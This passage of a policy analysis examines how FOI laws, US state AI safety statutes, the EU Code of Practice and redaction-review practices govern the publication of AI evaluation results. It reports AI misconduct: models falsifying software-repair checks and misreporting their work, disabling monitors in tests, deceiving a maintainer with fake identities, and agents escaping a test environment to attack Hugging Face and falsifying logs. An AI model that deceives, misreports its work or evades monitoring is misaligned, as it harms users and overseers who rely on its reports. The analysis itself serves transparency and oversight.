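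To withhold the count, AISI would have to rely mainly on sections 36 and 43. It could argue that publishing unwelcome results would make developers less willing to supply models, or reduce the named developer's sales. Section 36 also requires a minister to give a reasonable opinion that disclosure would cause harm. Officials might cite the loss of early access to Mythos 5.1, but the known reasons for that had little to do with AISI's reports. As in a claim for breach of confidence, customers' need to know would weigh heavily in favour of release.

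Section 35 would help protect the report if it were part of work on an AI bill. Once ministers had made their decision, however, the section would no longer protect statistical information that officials had used as background to it. The count of six in fifty is probably statistical information, but the evaluators' advice is not.

Which security exemptions apply depends on who was involved. If the NCSC supplied a paragraph, section 23 would protect it absolutely, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The working attack could be covered by section 24 or by section 31, which protects crime prevention. If CAISI contributed to the test, section 27 might apply to its material, though AISI would still have to weigh the public interest.

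A department may also refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. Time spent on redaction does not count towards that limit, but officials can refuse a request as vexatious if reviewing the material would be grossly oppressive. A request for every transcript from a large evaluation would risk refusal on that ground, unlike a request for a single count.

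### Refusing to confirm that a report exists

A British authority may refuse to say whether it holds a report if the answer would reveal exempt information. American agencies can do the same by giving what lawyers call a "Glomar" response, named after a ship the CIA used.

Ministers have refused to tell Parliament which models AISI tests, so officials might also refuse to tell a journalist. Such a refusal works best when officials are consistent. *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case, concerned a request about the tax authority's use of AI to check claims for research tax relief. The authority first confirmed that it held the information, then later refused to confirm or deny it. The tribunal ordered it to say whether it held the information, and then either supply it or give its grounds for refusing.

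AISI has publicly named GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 as models it has tested. Refusing to confirm a further report on either would be hard to justify, at least where the requester asked about the same kind of test. A refusal over Grok would be easier to defend, because ministers have never confirmed that AISI assessed it.

### British decisions on similar requests

Only one published request about AISI bears on how the system works, and it did not concern test results. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a question about the guests and budget for a conference AISI was holding in San Francisco. The department released part of the information within a week.

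A closer comparison for the journalist's request is a June 2026 decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on the Home Office's evaluation of AI tools it had piloted for processing asylum applications. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the Home Office could withhold the information under sections 35 and 41. The Home Office was testing tools for its own use, so the evaluation was probably closer to a live policy decision than an AISI report on a commercial product would be. But the decision shows that a department can withhold an AI evaluation without claiming any threat to national security.

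National security claims have also succeeded. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) rejected a complaint about DSIT's use of section 24 in response to a request connected with the 2024 general election. But DSIT released some of the information during the ICO's investigation, so a complaint can lead to disclosure even when it is rejected. In *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the Home Office had cited six exemptions in refusing to release any of the requested reports or their titles. The Commissioner accepted that the national security exemption applied, and the requester appealed. Withholding whole reports is easier to justify for a unit whose subject is security than for AISI, which has already published detailed findings on named models.

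### European access rules

Regulation 1049/2001 gives citizens and residents of the EU a right of access to documents held by the Commission. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this deadline once. If the Commission refuses, the requester asks it to reconsider and can then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

Under the exceptions in Article 4, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy, without weighing these against the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, legal advice or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, or would seriously undermine its internal decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of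 a document, the Commission must release the rest.

To refuse access, the Commission must normally examine each document and explain the harm disclosure would do, but for some investigation files the courts let it presume harm. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted documents from a cartel investigation to support a claim for damages. The Court of Justice accepted a general presumption that releasing such a file would harm both the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. While a presumption applies, the Commission need not examine each document or offer partial access. The requester must show that the presumption does not fit a particular document or identify an overriding public interest, for which a general appeal to transparency is rarely enough.

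No court appears to have decided whether this presumption covers an AI Act evaluation. The Commission would have a good argument that it does if it had opened proceedings against the developer. The 2026 implementing regulation limits who can see the file and what they can use it for, and courts have relied on similar limits in competition law. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act also supports that argument.

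The journalist would have a stronger claim if no proceedings were open. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2015), an environmental group requested studies of whether member states were applying EU environmental law. The Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that disclosing a study would cause harm if the study had become part of formal infringement proceedings, but not if it had yet to lead to a formal notice. By analogy, before opening a case, the Commission would have to assess an evaluation report individually rather than presume harm. It could still withhold the report if disclosure would undermine a specific inquiry, which might include its "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer.

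In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study of a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The Court of Justice rejected a general presumption of confidentiality for such reports, so the company had to identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how. If a court treated an AI evaluation like a drug trial, the developer would have to do the same, and would find it hard to justify withholding the model's name or a count that customers could reproduce. The whole report might stay secret if the court instead treated it like a cartel file.

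The Commission's practice of deleting evaluation data it no longer needs could also obstruct requests, because the regulation covers only documents the Commission still holds. In *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission* (2025), the Commission had refused a newspaper's request for its president's text messages with the head of Pfizer. The General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. If the Commission told a journalist that it no longer had any evaluation transcripts, it would probably have to explain when and why they were deleted.

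### What each law would probably release

The table shows how the three laws would apply to the report on fifty repairs, assuming that the test is complete, no CRADA protects the results and the Commission has opened no proceedings. The entries are analysis, since no decision exists on any of these requests.

| Part of the report | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
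| Model's name, count and test conditions | Probably release | Probably release | Probably release |
| Conclusion that the model was deceptive | Withhold if it is only in a draft | Depends on the public interest | Depends on whether a decision is pending |
| Model's false statements to its user | Probably release | Probably release | Probably release |
| Hidden reasoning | Probably withhold | Probably withhold | Probably withhold |
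| Description of the monitoring tool | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Private test tasks | Uncertain | Probably withhold while in use | Probably withhold while in use |
| Working attack on server software | Withhold if classified or protected by another statute | Withhold | Withhold |

A journalist could improve the odds of disclosure by splitting the request in two. The first letter would ask only for the model's name, the test conditions, the number of runs and the number of runs in which the model falsified its checks. The second would ask for the transcripts and the evaluators' conclusion. Officials could then answer the first letter without reviewing hundreds of pages, and it would cover less information that the developer might want to keep secret. If officials still refused, the court or regulator would have to decide whether the public may know how often the model falsified its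 checks.

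## Laws that make developers publish redacted safety reports

No law makes AISI or CAISI publish their unpublished results, so outsiders have to ask for them. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety documents, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to publish summaries. The three state laws also specify what a company may redact and what it must tell readers about the redactions.

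### What California requires

The earliest of these laws is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

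A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement.

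The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be likely enough to contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Evidence that a model falsified six of fifty software repairs would not be enough on its own to meet this definition. A developer could therefore comply without telling customers that its coding assistant misreports its work, unless it had included the finding in a catastrophic risk assessment.

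### What a developer may redact

SB 53 permits redactions that are necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It does not permit redactions merely to avoid embarrassment or losing customers. A developer could probably redact a description of its monitoring tool as a trade secret. To redact a working attack on another company's server software, it would have to rely on public safety, because the cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own systems.

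The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A useful label might read "two paragraphs on how our monitor detects edited test files, removed to protect our cybersecurity", while "confidential" alone would neither describe the redaction nor justify it. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

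The act does not require the developer to show the unredacted text to anyone outside the company. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the act's civil penalties, could presumably seek the text in a lawsuit. The maximum penalty for failing to publish a compliant document is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to a large developer's revenue.

A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by publishing a short summary, which is lawful because the act requires only summaries of assessments. For example, a developer that blacks out ten pages of a forty-page assessment of whether its model might evade control must explain each redaction. It could instead publish a two-page summary with no redactions to explain, although readers would see far less.

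The main safeguard against a selective summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might breach it by reporting a reassuring test score and omitting that the model had recognised the test. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest disagreement about what a test showed would probably not violate it.

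### Deception as a reportable incident

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include cases in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only category of incident that does not require actual harm, such as a death.

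The exclusion makes some sense. Developers build tests that tempt a model to disable its monitoring so they can find the weakness before release. If they had to report every test in which the model did so, the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports, and some might test less. A model's behavior in an artificial scenario is also weaker evidence of danger than the same behavior in ordinary work.

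A developer might see its model disable a monitor in half of all test runs and have no incident to report. Officials may therefore not hear about some of the best evidence of deception, since evaluators can record and repeat it most easily in tests. The developer might still have to summarise the result in its transparency report if the test formed part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

The exclusion does not cover every evaluation. Suppose a developer runs the fifty repairs only to measure coding skill, and the model unexpectedly alters the developer's monitoring logs to hide what it did. The exclusion should not apply, because the test was not designed to produce that behaviour. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and could reasonably conclude that a few edited logs did not.

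AISI's August 2026 incident would probably fall outside this category for a different reason. The definition requires deception against the developer, Anthropic, but the Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to deceive a software maintainer. AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra has the same problem. The exclusion would probably also apply to that test because AISI built the simulation to see whether the model would attack outsiders.

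### What California keeps confidential

Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

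Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law. A California Legislature analysis of late amendments shows that lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. In the final act, lawmakers explained that incident reports and assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

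That reason is convincing for an unfixed weakness but less so for a general statement of what went wrong. AISI has also warned that agents used internally might do harm without the usual filters. Customers and outside researchers cannot observe a model working inside its developer's systems, so if the developer's summary is confidential, they may have no other source of information.

From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The act does not require the report to cover the summaries of internal use.

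If the office reviewed three incidents in a year, it could report that all three involved deceptive techniques and that two arose from internal use. Those details would be informative, but readers might guess which companies were involved, as they could with AISI's anonymised results. The office might respond by publishing only the number of incidents, which would protect the companies but tell readers little about the risk.

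### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced most of the provisions that would have made the act different from California's law.

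The original version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter about redactions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish the audit's summary report with appropriate redactions.

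The transparency section of the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains neither duty. It requires the same framework and transparency reports as California, permits redactions on the same grounds, and has the same rules on explaining redactions and keeping the full text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' publication duties identical. But New York, unlike California, asks developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", so a regulator there might have a little more room to object to a vague document.

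The definition of a deceptive incident is also the same, including the exclusion for tests. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. Developers send these reports, along with summaries of risks from internal use, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and a report remains exempt if the office passes it to another government body.

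The office must produce its own annual report from 2028. The report must include anonymised incident data and any other information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, subject to similar limits on secrets and security. The office could therefore describe a pattern of deceptive behaviour that did not amount to a critical incident. However, it would first need to learn of the pattern, and the incident rules do not require developers to report conduct that falls short of a critical incident.

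Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk management guidance, the statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will help readers check who is covered but will contain no information about the models.

### Illinois and the published audit

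Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

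The process has four steps:

1. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on its premises.
2. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the publication and risk management rules. The report describes any material failures and the evidence the auditor examined.
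3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.
4. The developer sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The permitted redactions match California's. The developer, not the auditor, decides what to remove, and the Senate's text gives state officials access only to a redacted report. Officials would therefore be no more able than the public to judge what was removed. The text also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from disclosure, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

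A compliance auditor who compared the full findings of a risk assessment with the published summary could notice that the summary had left out the worst results. If the omission made the summary materially misleading, the developer would have broken the act and the auditor should report it. An ordinary reader of a California transparency report could not make that comparison. The auditor need not retest the model, however, whether by repeating the fifty repairs or by looking for deception that the developer missed.

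The Senate's text also requires developers to provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. The format could help researchers compare many reports, but it would not make vague summaries more precise.

Illinois otherwise keeps much the same information confidential. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that developers must send the emergency agency regular summaries of risks from internal use. They must also report incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. The Senate's text exempts both kinds of report from freedom of information requests, along with any of the auditor's notes that reach officials. The agency must produce an annual report with anonymised incident data by the start of 2029.

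### California's 2026 laws on auditors

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final act dropped the requirement. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that regulate the people who assess AI systems, as CIO Dive reported, but neither requires developers to hire an assessor.

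SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must develop the application rules and criteria by the start of 2028. Each designated organisation must then send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include any results about a model. The organisation may redact the report on grounds similar to SB 53's and must describe and justify what it removes.

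AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct them. The act's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to report the results, the deficiencies and the limits of the evidence to the company it audited. The act does not require either of them to publish the report. The state publishes the auditor's registration details, including its operating procedure, from which the auditor may redact trade secrets.

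In California, the public may therefore learn a lot about how an auditor works without learning what the auditor found. The table compares the five state laws.

| Law | What developers must publish | What the state receives | State's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, in confidence | From 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and transparency reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, in confidence; disclosure statements | From 2028 |
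| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary and redacted audit report | The redacted audit report; incident reports and internal-use summaries, in confidence | By 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Verification organisations' reports on their methods and independence | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | Auditors' registration details | None |

### The European Code of Practice

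The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework for managing those risks. They also write a Model Report for each model, which describes the risk assessment, the safeguards and the case for release.

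The AI Office gets much more information than the public does. Signatories give it the unredacted Model Report, unless national security law requires redactions. The report includes samples of the model's test inputs and outputs, so officials can examine some of the evidence themselves.

Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report, but only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A signatory may remove material to keep its safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

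"Sensitive commercial information" is a looser standard than "trade secret". A company could argue that an unflattering deception rate is commercially sensitive because competitors would advertise it. Under SB 53, it would have to show that the rate was a trade secret or fell under another listed ground. The code also does not require signatories to mark or justify their removals, so a European summary may look complete even though a Californian document would have to disclose the same gaps.

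However, the code covers more kinds of deception because it requires signatories to assess the risks of loss of control and harmful manipulation, without California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If a model falsified its checks and misled its supervisors, that could be evidence of a loss-of-control risk. The provider would probably have to discuss it in the full Model Report, though a sentence about "occasional misreporting" might satisfy the requirement for a high-level public description.

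### How developers have complied

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it has the longest compliance record of the state laws. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 that covered sabotage and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Developers had published system cards for years before the act, which lets them keep using that format.

Developers usually keep material out of system cards by choosing what to include. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave a count of serious flags. A developer that publishes such a count does not have to label the missing transcripts as redactions.

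Some longer risk reports have visible redactions. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic chose to publish a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The report included the company's detailed argument with some passages redacted, so readers could see that parts were missing.

Published frameworks also help outsiders check whether developers keep their commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that combined strong cyber capabilities with long-range autonomy. The group could make the allegation because both the framework and the system card were public, but it could not inspect the internal evidence behind OpenAI's answer.

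### Federal attempts to override state laws

The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. In the December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

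An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, as can a federal agency using powers Congress has given it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Despite the order, New York amended its act, Illinois required audits and California passed two more laws.

SB 53 also lets the emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Developers may then choose to follow that standard instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. If developers switched, the state's annual report could shrink because the office received fewer reports, even if incidents were just as common.

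A federal contract could have a more direct effect, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreement with a developer prohibited both sides from disclosing a test's results, and the developer had relied on that test in its risk assessment, the developer could argue that the agreement overrode its duty to summarise the results. It would have to show that the agreement was a binding contract, which is uncertain for a memorandum of understanding, and that no summary could comply with both the agreement and SB 53. Outsiders could not easily check the argument while the agreement was secret.

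### Results from government testing

None of these laws requires AISI, CAISI or the AI Office to publish its findings. The state laws require developers to publish, and the Code of Practice binds the companies that sign it. Under these rules, a government result becomes public only if a developer has to include it in one of its own documents.

A pre-release test does not trigger a transparency report, because SB 53 does not count giving access mainly for evaluation as deploying a model. When the developer releases the model, it must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. Stating that CAISI had tested the model for two weeks would probably be enough. The developer would have to summarise CAISI's findings only if they formed part of its own assessment of catastrophic risk.

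The results of a government test done after launch are even less likely to appear in a transparency report. Developers must publish the report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and a government finding does not trigger a new one. If the finding concerned a catastrophic risk, the developer could not lawfully keep making public statements about that risk that it knew to be materially false, but it could stop discussing the risk.

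Suppose CAISI finds before launch that a model falsified six of fifty software repairs and tells the developer privately. The developer fixes part of the problem, decides that the rest poses no catastrophic risk, and mentions CAISI's involvement in its system card. The developer has probably complied with all three states' laws. CAISI still holds the count of falsified repairs, the transcripts and its own assessment of the model, and no state law can require a federal agency to publish them.

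## How redactions are proposed, contested and checked

California's SB 53 requires developers to justify each redaction in their safety documents, but readers can't check the justification without seeing the redacted text. Anthropic has tried to solve this by showing the full text to an outside evaluator and letting it comment on the redactions. Regulators of medicines, online platforms, consumer products and cars have dealt with similar disputes for longer, and the medicines regulator has published figures on how often companies ask for secrecy without good reason.

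### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

METR, the evaluator that AISI hoped would review its August incident, first checked redactions for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. METR (2025) received drafts with and without the redactions. In its full review, METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance and found that the public version marked them accurately. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong forum post, praised the arrangement as a way to report risks without leaking sensitive information.

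Anthropic repeated the exercise in early 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared an unredacted draft showing its proposed redactions on 11 February and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR assessed the redactions on four criteria:

1. What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
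3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Does any of the hidden text bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The report had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the label on the fifth. It thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. A reader who saw only the redacted report could not have raised any of these minor objections.

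METR did not judge whether Anthropic's report should have included other information that Anthropic shared with it privately. Some of this information changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic told METR that its test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed was faulty, and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. It also disclosed that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of them. The report did not mark either omission, so readers know about them only because METR's review mentions them.

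METR also found a summary that was accurate but incomplete. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, five of them had first thought this likely or already possible and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

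Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR rephrased one minor point, about how training had changed between two models, and reported that it had done so. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

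### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published the 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

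*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

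For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers traced a sample of messages and found that these transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them a larger set, which covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of these transcripts, the reviewers found that agents had successfully falsified some of the recorded actions, always on a small scale. They would have missed this if they had checked only the redactions in the first set.

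OpenAI agreed at the outset that the authors could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could redact any non-public information. Since nearly everything they had learned was non-public, OpenAI could have removed most of the report. It used the power more narrowly:

- It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the authors' private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The authors paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.
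- It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.
- It removed some figures and parts of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts.

The three authors and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each removal. The authors also stated on the first page that, apart from the removals noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't see the removed material, but they have this assurance from the authors, who saw it.

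The scope of the investigation excluded more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period to be examined, which ended on 13 July, so the authors did not examine how agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The authors listed these exclusions, so readers could see what the investigation could not answer.

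The authors disclosed that they took no payment but used free computing credits, which they valued at about $400,000. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and warned that its summaries might be too favourable to the agents.

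A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents, guaranteed by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

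In both cases the company under review controlled the final text, and the reviewers' main protection was their freedom to describe the terms. When AISI or CAISI writes the report, it controls the text, and a developer that wants something removed has to ask. Four older regimes show how a public body can handle such requests.

### Clinical reports at the European Medicines Agency

In October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, started publishing the clinical reports that companies submit to support their applications. It does this under Policy 0070, which its management board adopted in 2014. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides which to accept.

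Garrido-Lestache (2024), in *Clinical data publication overview process and timelines*, sets out the steps for a new medicine:

1. While it is still assessing the medicine, the agency sends the company a draft list of documents to publish.
2. The company submits the documents with its proposed redactions, at the latest 30 days after the agency's expert committee gives its opinion on the medicine.
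3. The agency sends its conclusion on the redactions within 47 days of a valid submission.
4. The company has seven days to agree in writing to the conclusion on commercial information.
5. The company submits a final version, and the agency publishes it by day 84. The overall deadline is 120 days after the committee's opinion.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts a commercial redaction only if the information is not already public and its disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2017) lists five reasons for rejecting a claim: the information is already public, it contains nothing innovative, the public has an interest in knowing it, the company's justification is insufficient, or the justification is irrelevant. EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains that,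 in the published version, a black box with a red label marks each commercial redaction and a blue box marks personal data.

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year. Companies made 454 claims of commercial confidentiality, and the agency rejected 345 of them (76%). It found insufficient justification for 216 and rejected 172 because the information was already public, with some claims failing for more than one reason. The claims it accepted included laboratory methods and plans for future development. Commercial redactions appeared on 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about one page in 10,000, not counting the removal of patients' personal details.

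The pattern held during the pandemic. Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, reported that companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of the 46 Covid-19 procedures published in 2022, and that the agency accepted some of these redactions in three procedures. Companies probably make fewer weak claims when they know they must justify each one, but the first-year figures suggest that many still make them.

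The agency has been less successful at publishing on time. In its first year it had a backlog and missed its target of publishing within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine. It suspended the programme in December 2018 because of its move from London after Brexit, restarted it for Covid-19 medicines in 2020, and began a wider relaunch in September 2023 (Fernández López (2024), in *Legacy procedures*). A company seeking approval for a new non-Covid medicine in 2021 therefore did not have to redact any reports for publication.

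A company that disagrees with the agency can go to court. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, asked the agency to explain this option in its guidance, arguing that legal action after publication comes too late. In two cases about requests for documents, judges ordered the agency not to release them until the court had ruled, according to Allen & Overy's *CJEU dismisses EMA's appeals against suspension of decisions*. People who want more information can also sue. ALTIUS's *EU General Court* describes a ruling that let the agency withhold technical vaccine data because general concern about public health did not outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

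### Audit reports under the Digital Services Act

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act gives the company much more control. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as "very large". Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Within three months of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish the report, its assessment of the risks its service creates, and its response to the audit.

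The company may, without permission, remove information from the public reports if it is confidential, or if publishing it would expose significant security weaknesses in the company's service, undermine public security or harm users. But it must send the complete reports to the Commission and its national regulator, with a statement of its reasons for each removal. Regulators can therefore compare the complete and public versions, which Illinois officials cannot do if they receive only a redacted audit of an AI developer.

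The article does not require the platform to publish its reasons, or the regulator to approve them. A reader who suspects that a platform has removed too much has no special right of appeal, but can complain to a regulator or request the full report under the EU's access law. The Commission can investigate and fine the platform, which can then challenge the decision in court.

Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024, and some of the conduct the audits covered dated from August 2023, about 15 months earlier. The Commission does not appear to have published a count of removals under Article 42, and outsiders cannot tell whether platforms remove information as sparingly as drug companies must under Policy 0070.

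### Notice to manufacturers under section 6(b)

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission often writes its own findings about a company's product, as AISI and CAISI do. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to consult the manufacturer before it publishes information from which the public could readily identify that company. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The commission sends the company a summary of the information at least 15 days before publication and invites comments.
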